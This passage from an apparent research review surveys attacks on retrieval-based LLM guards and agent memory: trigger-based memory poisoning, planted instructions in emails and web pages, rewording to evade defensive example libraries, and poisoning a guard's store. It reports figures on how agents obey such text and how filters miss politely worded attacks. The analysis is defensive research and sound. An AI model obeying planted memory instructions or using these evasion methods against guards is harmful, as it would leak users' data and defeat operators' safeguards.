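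A poisoned passage that ranks high in the search doesn't always change the model's answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif reused ten of their passages, which disparaged Harry Potter, in a chat application that searched the Harry Potter books. At least one was among the three retrieved passages for 65% of 20 questions, but only 35% of the answers turned negative. The same message without the optimized text reached the top three for 5% of questions and changed no answers.

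### Triggers in agent memory

In AgentPoison, the attacker puts the same short trigger in the planted entries and the later request. The attacker chooses the trigger so that any text containing it maps to a small, otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The search then returns the planted entries for requests with the trigger and the usual entries for all others. Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, answering questions and managing health records. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by only 0.74% on average, and the retrieval rate was 62% with a single planted entry.

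The end-to-end success rate of 63% is harder to interpret. In one test of the question-answering agent, a rival attack had a retrieval rate of 1.2% but an end-to-end success rate of 45.1%. That agent got about half its questions wrong even without an attack, so ordinary mistakes probably counted as successful attacks. The retrieval results are therefore stronger evidence than the figures for harm. The paper also puts the share of planted entries below 0.1%, but two entries among 700 health-record memories are 0.3%.

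AgentPoison's attacker could write directly to the store. Many current agents instead use a language model to select, split and rewrite what goes into memory. When Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to three such memory systems, it succeeded in 0% to 31% of cases, compared with 43% to 72% when the store kept text unchanged. The rewriting step often dropped the trigger or separated it from the harmful content.

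MemPoison was designed to work despite that step. The attacker only converses with the agent, and phrases the planted statement so that the trigger looks like a name and is part of the content. It had the highest success rate, 95%, on a personal assistant that used the Mem0 memory system. A larger store gave little protection, because the planted entry still ranked first over 95% of the time among 7,000 ordinary entries.

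The attack's success rate depended heavily on which model decided what to store. In Hermes, one of the two agents in the MPBench tests, the attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. When another program wrote the memory and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from it, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Claude was thus much better at keeping the planted statement out of memory than at ignoring it once it was stored.

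Attackers can put the trigger in their own requests when they target a guard, but when they target an agent's memory, the trigger has to get into a victim's request through a shared document or a phrase the victim is likely to use.

### Attackers who do not know the encoder

All four text attacks were designed with full access to an encoder. Many operators use public encoders, so an attacker may well have the same one. Safety Context Retrieval, for example, uses a public encoder named in its paper. The attacker doesn't need to see the store. Passages that Zhong and colleagues optimized for encyclopedia questions also reached the top 20 for 94% of questions in a collection of financial texts.

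Attacks built for one encoder vary in how well they work on another. Zhong and colleagues' passages succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a closely related encoder and never on an unrelated one. AgentPoison's triggers transferred well among five public encoders and to a closed one from OpenAI. MemPoison's triggers transferred between many pairs of eight encoders, with weaker results on aMPNet.

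A likely reason is that a trigger appears in both texts, and shared unusual words should raise similarity under almost any encoder. A hub, which is a passage of gibberish that resembles thousands of normal questions, instead depends on the peculiarities of one encoder. If this is right, keeping the encoder secret would protect a library from hubs but not from triggers, and an attacker who can plant a copy of a future request wouldn't need to know the encoder.

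### Rewording the request

The closest evidence on the request side comes from guards that classify embeddings. In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that adding certain words to the end of almost any text raises or lowers its similarity to other texts, sometimes by several times the normal spread of scores. These words significantly weakened classifiers that use embeddings to judge whether a text is harmful. They tested encoders including gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which Safety Context Retrieval uses. They also propose correcting, without retraining, the uneven distribution of embeddings that makes the attack possible.

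A library might respond differently from a classifier. If the added words raised a request's similarity to every entry by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and top-k retrieval would return the same examples. Words that separate a text from its own paraphrases are a greater threat, because they could push the best entries below poorer ones. A system with a minimum score, such as DeepResearchGuard, could also be left with no examples if the added words lowered all the scores, even if the ranking didn't change.

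No study has tested whether an attacker can reword requests so that a defensive library's search misses the right entries. Zhong and colleagues mention manipulated queries as a separate line of attack but did not study them. Yu and colleagues altered requests to a system that retrieved examples, but they studied classification tasks and aimed to change the model's answer, not the search results. Attacks that optimized prompts against RePD often succeeded, but they targeted the whole system, so it is unclear whether the search or the model failed. Choi and colleagues tested MEMBRANE with jailbreaks that were not written to avoid its search, and they leave out attackers who know both its store and its guard prompt.

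The missing experiment would be fairly simple. For each successful rewording, researchers would record the best entry's rank before and after the change, then add that entry to the prompt by hand to separate search failures from coverage gaps. Until somebody does this, we can only guess how easy it is to evade the search by rewording a request, though the results on classifiers suggest that it would not be very hard.

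### Searching by technique and checking relevance

MEMBRANE is designed to make its search depend less on topic and wording. Each entry describes an attack strategy, the action requested and the kind of harm, and the encoder embeds that description together with the conditions for blocking and permitting. One entry on persuasion can then apply to requests about many topics. But the encoder embeds the incoming request as the user wrote it, so a disguise can still change the request's embedding, even if the stored descriptions contain no surface detail.

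Choi and colleagues tested how far the entries generalize by building the store from one attack and testing it on the others. Compared with tests where the attacks matched, F1 fell from 92.8 to 80.8 on chat requests and from 79.0 to 69.5 on agent tasks. They describe this as keeping 87% and 88% of the performance, but much of that performance doesn't come from the store. Filling an empty store raised F1 by 32.6 points on chat requests and by only 10.7 on agent tasks. A loss of 12.0 points therefore leaves well over half the store's benefit on chat requests, while a loss of 9.5 leaves almost none on agent tasks. The comparison is rough because the averages cover slightly different tests.

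MEMBRANE's relevance critic can also help because the system first retrieves more entries than it needs. In the example above, retrieving five entries for the reworded request would return H, G, C, A and B. If the critic rejected H and G as irrelevant, the same three refusals would remain as before the rewording. The critic could not recover an entry missing from the larger set, and because it processes the same disguised request, the disguise might cause errors in its relevance judgments too.

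Removing the critic raised the attack success rate from 9.1% to 12.7% on chat requests and from 25.9% to 28.9% on agent tasks. The critic's benefit is modest, given that it produces 84% of the text the guard's models generate. It also doesn't reliably catch planted entries. In the poisoning test covered in the next section, it removed between a third and 44% of those that were retrieved.

### Word search, filters and paraphrasing

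Searching by words as well as embeddings would stop some attacks. Zhong and colleagues' planted passages never reached the top 20 under BM25, a word-matching method, even when they were designed to beat it. A hybrid search that combines both scores should therefore resist hubs made of gibberish. It may do less against triggers, because BM25 gives extra weight to rare words that two texts share. Wang and colleagues suggest that hybrid search might weaken MemPoison but did not test it. Word matching could also recover an entry such as D if an attacker changed the request's disguise but kept its harmful terms, though replacing those terms with synonyms would get around this.

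Perplexity filters flag text that a language model predicts poorly, such as gibberish. Perplexity computed with GPT-2, a small model, separated Zhong and colleagues' planted passages from genuine ones almost perfectly. Ben-Tov and Sharif found the same for their original attack, but versions that also optimized for fluency kept most of their success after filtering. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) also reports planted documents that are nonsensical but hard to detect by perplexity.

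Stricter filtering also removes useful entries. Moving from a lenient threshold to the strictest one tested cut MemPoison's success rate from 88% to 40%, but it also lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 86% to 71%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a more basic problem with filtering requests: fluent jailbreaks based on role-play or a sequence of innocent questions look like normal traffic. An evasive request like the one in the example would probably pass such a filter.

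Paraphrasing stopped AgentPoison in one study but only slightly weakened it in another, under different test conditions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, AgentPoison succeeded 50% of the time on the driving agent after another model had rephrased each request, compared with 55% to 60% without the defense. Wang and colleagues used a different agent and paraphrased the stored entries as well as the requests, which gives the trigger two chances to disappear, and AgentPoison's success rate fell to zero. MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time, because the rewriting models tend to preserve anything that looks like a name.

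Paraphrasing requests might hurt a defensive library more than it hurts an agent's memory. Rewriting a request in plain language could expose the harmful question behind its disguise, which would help the model refuse. But Safety Context Retrieval matches requests to stored examples largely by disguise, so the same rewriting could make the search miss the relevant examples. An operator who paraphrases requests would probably need to search with both the original and the paraphrase.

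## Attacks carried out through live write paths

Most attackers in the previous section could put their text directly into the store. An outsider usually has to use a channel meant for normal use, such as a conversation, an email or a feedback form, and the system may drop or rewrite the text before storing it. The most direct evidence on defensive libraries comes from a single poisoning test of MEMBRANE. The other tests in this section attacked agent memories.

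### Poisoning MEMBRANE's own store

Choi and colleagues first filled MEMBRANE's store normally, from 80 harmful and 80 harmless requests, and then added poisoned entries at rates of 10% and 20%. These entries either marked harmless requests as ones to block, so that the guard would reject legitimate users' requests, or marked harmful requests as ones to permit, so that jailbreaks would pass.

The researchers tried each goal with two attackers. One controls the feedback that MEMBRANE learns from but can't see inside the system, so every false lesson has to pass through the planner, the writer and the validator. The other knows the exact format of an entry and writes finished entries straight into the database. The researchers also suppressed the guard's normal operation during the attack, which presumably made it easier to plant false lessons.

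| How the poison got in | Poison rate | FRR, goal: more refusals | ASR, goal: jailbreaks | FRR, goal: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Feedback | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Feedback | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Direct writes | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Direct writes | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Direct writes, weight 0.1 | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
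| Direct writes, weight 0.1 | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

The attempts to let jailbreaks through failed. Poisoned feedback raised the ASR from 2.1% to at most 2.5%, and direct writes never raised it above the starting rate. The attempts to cause refusals were more successful, and at a poison rate of 20% they raised the FRR from 10.8% to 15.4% through feedback and to 32.1% through direct writes.

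All these rates are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each test used 240 requests. If so, the rise in ASR from 2.1% to 2.5% means one more harmful request succeeded, and the rise in FRR to 15.4% means eleven more refusals. Both changes could be chance. The rise in FRR to 32.1% means 51 more refusals, which is too many to be chance.

The retrieval figures are harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues report that direct writes at the 20% rate put poisoned entries in 9.2% of retrieved sets, and that the relevance critic removed 44% of the poisoned entries retrieved. But if only 9.2% of requests received a poisoned entry, the poison could hardly have caused an additional 21% of requests to be refused. The 9.2% may instead be the share of all retrieved entries that were poisoned. Because the search returns five entries per request, poisoned entries could then have reached up to 46% of requests,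 which would be consistent with the added refusals.

### Why refusals rose and jailbreaks did not

Choi and colleagues say the ASR is low because retrieved entries enter the guard's prompt as "non-authoritative context" and the guard still judges the request itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because the guard handles false reasons for blocking the same way, and those tripled the refusals.

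Genuine entries probably counteract the two kinds of poison to different degrees. A harmful request of a familiar kind also retrieves genuine entries with good reasons to block it, and a planted permission has to outweigh them. A harmless request may retrieve nothing that clearly supports allowing it, so one false reason to block could be enough to get it blocked. If this is right, a planted permission would be most dangerous in a coverage gap, where no genuine entry gives a reason to block the request. The poisoning test doesn't seem to have covered that case.

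The harmful requests also seem to have been fairly easy to block. The unpoisoned guard let through 2.1% of them, compared with 16.0% for PAIR in the main experiments and 22.3% for PAP, an attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. Poison might have more effect on requests that the guard only just blocks. In a separate experiment, the guard without any memory let through an average of 52.8% of harmful requests across seven settings, so an attacker who could cancel out the stored entries would get many more requests through.

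Direct writes caused a denial of service on the topics the attacker chose. An operator would probably notice, because users complain when their requests are refused. The operator could then read the entries and delete the false ones individually.

The test does not include an attacker who has both write access and the guard's prompt. Such an attacker could write permissions that fit the way the guard reads its entries, which seems the most likely way to turn poisoning into a jailbreak. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the omission and say that this case calls for access control and monitoring. The case is plausible because the paper's appendix includes the guard's prompt template, so anyone attacking an unmodified copy of MEMBRANE would already have it.

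### What a weight of 0.1 does

Direct-write attacks stopped working when Choi and colleagues gave unvetted entries a weight of 0.1. The search no longer returned any of them, and both error rates went back to roughly their starting levels.

The effect was so complete because MEMBRANE ranks entries by weight times rescaled similarity. An unvetted entry has a weight of 0.1, so it scores only 0.1 even when it matches the request perfectly, while an ordinary entry with a cosine similarity of 0 scores 0.5. The unvetted entry could outrank only entries with a cosine below −0.8, which ordinary texts hardly ever have. In practice, the low weight therefore keeps unvetted entries out of the results, provided the store holds enough vetted entries to fill them.

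Honest new entries would also sit in quarantine until somebody approved them, so the operator would lose some of the speed that makes example libraries attractive. As tested, the measure doesn't help against poisoned feedback, because entries that pass through the normal pipeline get a weight of 1. It also assumes that an attacker who can write entries can't write their weights, which signatures and authority rules would have to guarantee.

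### Five attacks on agent memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. When another user's request mentions an item the attacker has chosen, such as a patient's ID, the attack tries to make the agent use a different patient's data.

The other four attackers never talk to the agent. They publish or send text and wait for the agent to read it. In *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the text is on a web page. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), it is in an email or a calendar invitation. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026), it is hidden in material that a user later gives the agent along with an unrelated question. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues,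 2026), a benchmark covering five memory systems, adds it once to the result of a tool call and follows the agent through as many as 59 later tasks. The planted text is typically meant to make the agent leak data, contact an outsider or give false information.

| Study | Memory systems | Models | Planted | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, MINJA | RAP (shopping), EHRAgent (health records), a question-answering agent | GPT-4, GPT-4o | 98.2% | 76.8% |
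| Yang and colleagues, Zombie Agents | Purpose-built web agent with 3,000 entries | Gemini-2.5-Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | About 240 copies from 300 rounds | About 77% with raw history, 3% to 15% with condensed history |
| Torres and colleagues | A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta, MemoryOS | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama 3.1 8B | About 98% | About 60% |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenClaw; Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 73.7%; 66.9% | 55.5%; 81.7% |
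| Yang and colleagues, MemoryDojo | A-Mem, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0, Memora | GPT-5.6-Luna (three others in further tests) | 61% to 99% | 8% to 21% of all later tasks |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, but here it ran on other companies' models, so its row is not evidence of how Anthropic's own models would behave.

The last column mixes different measures. In the test of OpenClaw and Claude Code, the second stage started from a memory that already held the planted rule, and the user asked for the kind of task the rule concerned. MemoryDojo counts every later task, including unrelated ones. The rate for A-Mem in MemoryDojo is 21% by that count, but 46% if a run counts as affected when at least one later task goes wrong. Part of the spread in the column therefore comes from how the rates are counted, and the rest comes from how the text enters the memory, how many copies there are, what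 the memory does with them and how the model treats the text it retrieves.

### How the text gets in

MINJA is the closest of the five to an attack on a guard, because users can send text directly to a guard and often share its library. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent store every completed task. RAP stores only the tasks whose results satisfied the user, but this check offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

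Each stored record contains a request and the agent's own reasoning, so MINJA's attacker can't write the reasoning directly. Instead, the attacker asks questions that lead the agent to produce false reasoning, which it did for at least 95% of attack queries on average in each setup. GuardAgent's own model similarly writes the checking plans in its archived cases. MINJA suggests that a user might be able to influence those plans too, though nobody has tried this on GuardAgent.

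For the other attackers, success depended heavily on the channel. Huang and colleagues delivered the same content as plain text, a PDF and an image. OpenClaw saved the planted rule 99.4% of the time from plain text, 67.2% from the PDF and 54.5% from the image. For Claude Code, the rates were 91.4%, 61.9% and 47.5%. The researchers suggest that plain text goes straight into the task, whereas a PDF or image needs an extra tool call, after which the agent is more likely to treat the content as untrusted. Claude Code also saved text that sounded like the user more often (83.0%) than impersonal text with the same aim (48.1%). On OpenClaw, the difference was under two points.

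In the MPBench tests, which also included OpenClaw, about 5% of attacks both entered the agent's memory and later changed its behavior. Multiplying the two rates in the new test gives about 41%. The tests used different models, and some of the hostile text in MPBench arrived in a block that OpenClaw was told to distrust, whereas in the new test the user supplied the material and then set a matching task. An eightfold difference on one agent is a good reason not to quote a single figure for how easily an agent's memory can be poisoned.

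### Copies and competition

Yang and colleagues ran their web agent through 300 rounds of tasks that led it to the hostile page. About 240 copies of the payload ended up in the store, and about 23 of the top 50 search results were malicious even for unrelated requests. Torres and colleagues object that a memory with simple deduplication would never have accepted hundreds of copies, and that the researchers tested their own agent rather than an established system.

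Both objections are fair. MEMBRANE rejects a new entry whose cosine similarity to an existing one is above 0.85, which would eliminate nearly all exact copies. But the first objection applies only to the searchable store. Zombie Agents also included an agent that keeps a rolling window of recent text, where the payload needed only three rounds of exposure. The payload made the agent reread the hostile page at every step, so a fresh copy was always in the window.

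The later studies show that repetition isn't necessary. Torres and colleagues sent a single email or invitation to agents whose memories already held a simulated work week, and found the planted text stored in about 98% of trials. Deduplication would not have helped, since each attack used only one message.

Genuine entries on the same subject can crowd out planted ones, but not reliably. Dong and colleagues used 15 attack queries for each target and increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100. MINJA's later success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it stayed near 98% in the shopping test. Dong and colleagues suggest that queries in the first set are short and similar across patients, so a request about the targeted patient retrieves many harmless records about others.

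In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues loaded about 48 harmless conversations into each memory before the attack. The share of later tasks affected fell from 14.3% to zero for Letta and from 8.4% to 5.3% for Memora. Even so, at least one later task went wrong in 45% of Memora's runs.

Competition from other entries probably protects a guard less than it protects an assistant, because someone attacking a guard can match the planted entry to a request they send themselves.

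### What the memory keeps and returns

Condensing what the agent has read removes some planted text. In the Zombie Agents test, the attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the memory kept the raw history, about 12% when the agent stored reflections on it, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. In MemoryDojo, only Mem0, which extracts short facts, stored the planted text much less often than the other systems.

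| Memory system, with GPT-5.6-Luna | Planted | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time but returned it in only a third of later tasks. It keeps whole sessions, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored session contained the planted text word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. Memora also extracts facts, but its search can follow a link from a harmless fact back to the full session, which includes the planted text.

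Designers of defensive libraries must also choose whether to rewrite text before storing it. Safety Context Retrieval and GuardAgent put stored text into the prompt nearly unchanged. MEMBRANE stores rewritten conditions, which should remove much of an attacker's wording, though a false condition can survive the rewriting.

### Advice or instruction

Agents don't always act on the planted text they retrieve. In four of the five MemoryDojo systems, the agent acted on the text in about a quarter of the tasks where it was retrieved. In the fifth, Mem0, it did so in 14%. Yang and colleagues then had another model rewrite the text, using feedback from practice runs and a description of each memory system. With Letta, the share of tasks where the text was retrieved rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of those tasks where the agent acted on it rose from 24% to 64%.

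The model affected the results as much as the wording did. GLM-5.3-Flash received the same optimized text through Letta in every later task and obeyed it in 15% of them. GPT-5.4-mini received it through Graphiti in 38% of later tasks and obeyed it in almost none. Returning a poisoned entry is a failure of the search, but the model may still not obey the entry.

Torres and colleagues found that ExpeL was the least vulnerable of their five agents. Attacks on it had later effects in 28% to 63% of trials, depending on the model. ExpeL stores records of past attempts, and they think it resists attacks better because it treats these memories as earlier examples rather than established facts. This seems encouraging for defensive libraries, which also store examples.

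There are two reasons for doubt. First, ExpeL followed an ordinary injected command 92% of the time, apparently on first reading it, so it has no general resistance to hostile text. Second, the planted emails contained false facts and instructions rather than forged examples. An agent that uses its memory for examples of what to do might discount a stray fact about an email address but still copy a forged record of how somebody handled a similar task. Gemini's imitation of harmful demonstrations, described earlier, suggests this.

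MEMBRANE has the most robust design in this evidence, with stored entries informing a guard that judges the request itself. DeepResearchGuard gives its stored verdicts more authority, so a false verdict would also have more influence.

Softer wording also helps an attacker avoid detection. Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two versions, one as orders and the other as polite statements or false facts. PromptArmor caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite versions, an even wider gap than in the MPBench tests. The agents mostly acted on both versions. The main exception was actions that broke a limit the user had set, such as never sending an email without review. Polite text often failed in those cases because the agents treated it as optional.

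### After the text is stored

Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that retrieves it, acts on it and saves a record of the task may copy the instruction into the new record. With the optimized text in MemoryDojo, between 37% and 63% of the tasks that retrieved the planted instruction received at least one of these later copies, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues note that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. An operator who deletes only the original entry would leave the copies in place. A defensive library that learns from its own verdicts could have the same problem.

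Time alone doesn't reliably remove planted text. Huang and colleagues gave the agents five harmless tasks between planting and testing. The planted calendar rule worked 93.3% of the time on Claude Code, down from 96.7%, while the email rule's success rate on OpenClaw fell from 36.7% to 10.0%. Each figure probably comes from about 30 trials, so the drop on Claude Code may be a difference of one trial.

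They also tried placing a safety reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation and to ask before disclosing information because of a stored rule. On Claude Code, the share of PDFs that planted the calendar rule fell from 83.3% to 6.7%, but for plain text it fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made no difference, and the rule still worked 96.7% of the time.

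Torres and colleagues got better results by adding a separate check at retrieval. A model scored each candidate memory before storage and screened memories again when the agent retrieved them. Under the strictest settings, average attack success fell below 12% for three of the four models and to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. Their attackers did not know about the checks, so these rates are probably lower than an informed attacker would achieve.

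## Tests with attacks the library has not seen

An attacker who cannot write to a library can still look for a jailbreak that it doesn't cover. Researchers have tested defenses against "new" attacks in several ways, and the results depend heavily on which examples each defense had been given before the test. Some libraries already held examples of the attack, while others held only examples of a related attack or nothing similar. Some of the defenses in this section retrain a guard instead of retrieving examples.

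### New attacks with examples already in the store

Chen and colleagues tested Safety Context Retrieval against three attacks that they treat as new. Skeleton Key presents the request as authorized research, ReNeLLM hides the harmful question in a table or program to complete, and the third attack translates the request into Marathi. For each attack, they first added 100 matching entries to the library's 50,000 plainly worded ones, then sent about 100 other requests disguised in the same way. The test therefore measures how well the library handles a known disguise on a new topic, not how well it handles a new attack before matching entries are added.

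They also tested four attacks they call common. GCG-T appends a suffix optimized in advance, ICA fills the prompt with 50 examples of compliance, and TAP, like PAIR, uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the ASR averaged over three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Attack | Matching entries added | No defense | Fixed refusals | Safety Context Retrieval |
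|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | 100 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 100 | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Translation | 100 | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG-T | None described | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ICA | None described | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | None described | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP | None described | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |

Skeleton Key succeeded half as often against retrieval with matching entries as against fixed refusals. Examples of a different jailbreak did not protect as well as matching ones. When Chen and colleagues used fixed refusals of ReNeLLM prompts, 42.5% of Skeleton Key attacks succeeded.

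The four common attacks may have been newer to the library than the three "new" ones. According to the paper's introduction, the starting store is filled with common jailbreaks, but the description of the experiments mentions only plainly worded requests. If the store held only those requests, the system more than halved the success of the four attacks without any examples of them, presumably because the search found refusals on similar topics. The safety instruction that accompanies the examples may also have contributed to the reduction.

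The search itself worked well. Chen and colleagues varied the store from 500 to 50,000 entries and checked whether the four retrieved examples came from the same attack as the request. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the examples almost always matched, even when the store held only 8 to 16 entries from that attack. Accuracy was lower for translated requests, which Chen and colleagues attribute to multilingual prompts already in the store.

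However, good retrieval did not guarantee a refusal. Skeleton Key still succeeded 20.4% of the time, even though the search nearly always found the right examples. No translated attack succeeded, even though the search worked less well on those attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, matching examples lowered Skeleton Key's success rate only from 42.9% to 32.6%. Most of the remaining successes must therefore be coverage gaps in which the model was given relevant refusals and complied anyway. Adding more entries of the same kind would probably not help much.

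Putting more retrieved examples in the prompt lowered the average attack success rate over Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM only slightly, from 18.5% with two examples to 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. Even this improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives two different results for one setting. With four examples, ReNeLLM succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 15% of the time in one table and 21% in another.

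The effect on ordinary work was small on average but uneven.

| Model | Programming, without → with | School mathematics, without → with | Exam questions, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6% → 57.3% | 82.3% → 80.2% | 62.6% → 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% → 78.7% | 82.9% → 79.8% | 70.7% → 70.0% |
| Mistral-7B | not applicable | 45.8% → 47.4% | 56.5% → 56.8% |

The mathematics score fell from 82.3% to 80.2%, but the paper describes this as an improvement. The paper also attributes Llama's changes to randomness, which is plausible for the smaller changes. Randomness is a less plausible explanation for Qwen's gain of almost 12 points in programming, and it is strange that four refusals would make a model better at writing code.

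Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the defense depends on the quality and breadth of its store and may struggle with highly novel attacks. They add that the search may choose poor examples for complex or ambiguous requests, that people still need to check new entries, and that the extra computation could matter for services with heavy traffic.

### Altered versions of a known attack

Attackers usually respond to a new defense by changing the attack slightly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for testing defenses in this situation. The benchmark gives a defense one or a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies, then tests it on new requests that use the same strategies, and then on requests that use altered versions. For instance, the examples might hide harmful questions in tables and programs, while the altered version hides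 them in a paragraph to complete. Chen and colleagues took their Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM prompts from this benchmark but report no separate results for altered versions.

Peng and colleagues assume somebody detects a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. A language model then writes up to 1,000 imitations of it, each about a different harmful topic, and the defense learns from these and from harmless requests. They compare five defenses. One, Guard Few-shot, is a defensive library that puts the five examples most similar to the request into a guard's prompt. Another retrains the guard, a model with 8 billion parameters. The other three are text-matching filters, a simple classifier trained on embeddings, and a protective text appended to each request.

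Retraining on one example of each strategy worked best, reducing the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for the altered ones. The library was less effective, but altering the strategies weakened it less than it weakened the filters and the embedding classifier. A language model that reads the retrieved examples can presumably recognize a similar trick in a new form, which a fixed pattern cannot do.

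Adding 1,000 imitations per strategy to the observed examples used to retrain the guard reduced the attack success rate, averaged over both kinds of test, from 12% to about 1.3%. Using a better model to generate the imitations helped less consistently. Safety Context Retrieval also produces many entries from one discovery, but it requires the attack technique itself, while Peng and colleagues' method requires only one example of an attack the technique produced.

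All five defenses refused more harmless requests than the original system did. Retraining increased refusals the least, partly because the researchers set its blocking threshold to preserve the original refusal rate. They measured refusals on real chat requests, filtered to remove inappropriate content, so few of the requests would have looked dangerous.

Any defense of this type lets the first successful attack through. Peng and colleagues conclude that rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges or does limited harm each time, but may be inadequate when one answer can cause serious damage. The same limit applies to a library that an operator updates after each discovery. Chen and colleagues say their library outperforms rapid-response retraining, but their experiments compare it only with two fixed prompts.

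### Attacks withheld entirely

Choi and colleagues tested MEMBRANE more strictly. They withheld one of six attacks at a time, filled the store from the other five, and then sent the guard a stream of requests, half made with the withheld attack and half harmless. They ran one version with the store frozen and another that kept learning. The learning version judged each request before learning from it, and no harmful behavior appeared twice.

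The test used PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM, the persuasion attack PAP, FlipAttack (which scrambles the order of letters or words) and AutoDAN-Turbo (which keeps its own searchable library of strategies that have worked). The chat requests came from HarmBench and the agent tasks from AgentHarm, a similar benchmark. The table shows the ASR for each withheld attack next to the rate from the main experiments, in which the store had been filled using all the attacks. The figures for the learning version come from the last part of the stream.

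| Attack | Chat: attack seen | Chat: withheld, frozen | Chat: withheld, learning | Agent: attack seen | Agent: withheld, frozen | Agent: withheld, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 16.0% | 17.2% | 16.4% | 44.3% | 42.0% | 23.2% |
| TAP | 8.2% | 15.9% | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% | 14.3% |
| PAP | 22.3% | 46.6% | 27.0% | 53.2% | 73.9% | 34.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.3% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 11.9% | 31.2% | 1.8% |
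| FlipAttack | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 33.0% | 6.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 20.5% | 32.8% | 20.7% | 42.8% | 53.4% | 39.9% |

With the store frozen, persuasion attacks succeeded 46.6% of the time on chat requests and 73.9% on agent tasks. Learning from the stream cut these rates to 27.0% and 34.5%. It also improved the combined F1 score by more than chance would explain in all 12 streams except PAIR on chat requests. But the final rates are for a guard that had already processed many examples of the attack. The first people to use a new attack would have success rates closer to those with the frozen store.

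Even with a store filled using all the attacks, MEMBRANE let through 53.2% of PAP attacks, 44.3% of PAIR attacks and 42.8% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on agent tasks. Choi and colleagues note that these attacks produce coherent, natural text, which is hard to detect for any guard that sees only the request. Scrambled letters and tables with missing entries are easier to recognize.

MEMBRANE still had the highest F1 score of the guards compared for every attack on both benchmarks, but some of its leads could easily be chance. For example, against AutoDAN-Turbo on 320 harmful and 320 harmless chat requests, it scored 87.4, while GuardReasoner, a guard trained for the purpose, scored 86.5.

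Most of the store's benefit came from very few examples. On chat requests, seven harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart, raised F1 by about 20 points, and 80 pairs raised it by 32.6. On agent tasks, eight pairs gave 7.3 of the eventual 10.7 points. Later examples of a strategy already in the store mostly refined existing entries and added few new ones.

The benefit also depends on the model that reads the entries. When Choi and colleagues repeated the chat tests with other models, AutoDAN-Turbo requests got past the guard 8.8% of the time with Qwen3-32B and 85.0% with Qwen3-4B. But on agent tasks, Qwen3-32B refused 35% to 48% of harmless requests, compared with 7% to 14% for the 8-billion-parameter model in the main experiments.

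### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

Choi and colleagues based their design partly on *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026), which they say reconstructs unseen attacks from small combinations of techniques found in earlier ones. This suggests that attackers reuse a limited set of techniques. If so, a library could cover new attacks with a manageable number of entries. MEMBRANE therefore sorts attacks into eight named strategies, with a ninth category for anything else.

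The withheld-attack results support a weaker version of this idea. Without any memory, the guard let through 52.8% of harmful chat requests. With a frozen store that had no entries about the attack being tested, it let through an average of 23.5% of that attack's requests. Entries about five attacks therefore seem to have helped considerably against a sixth.

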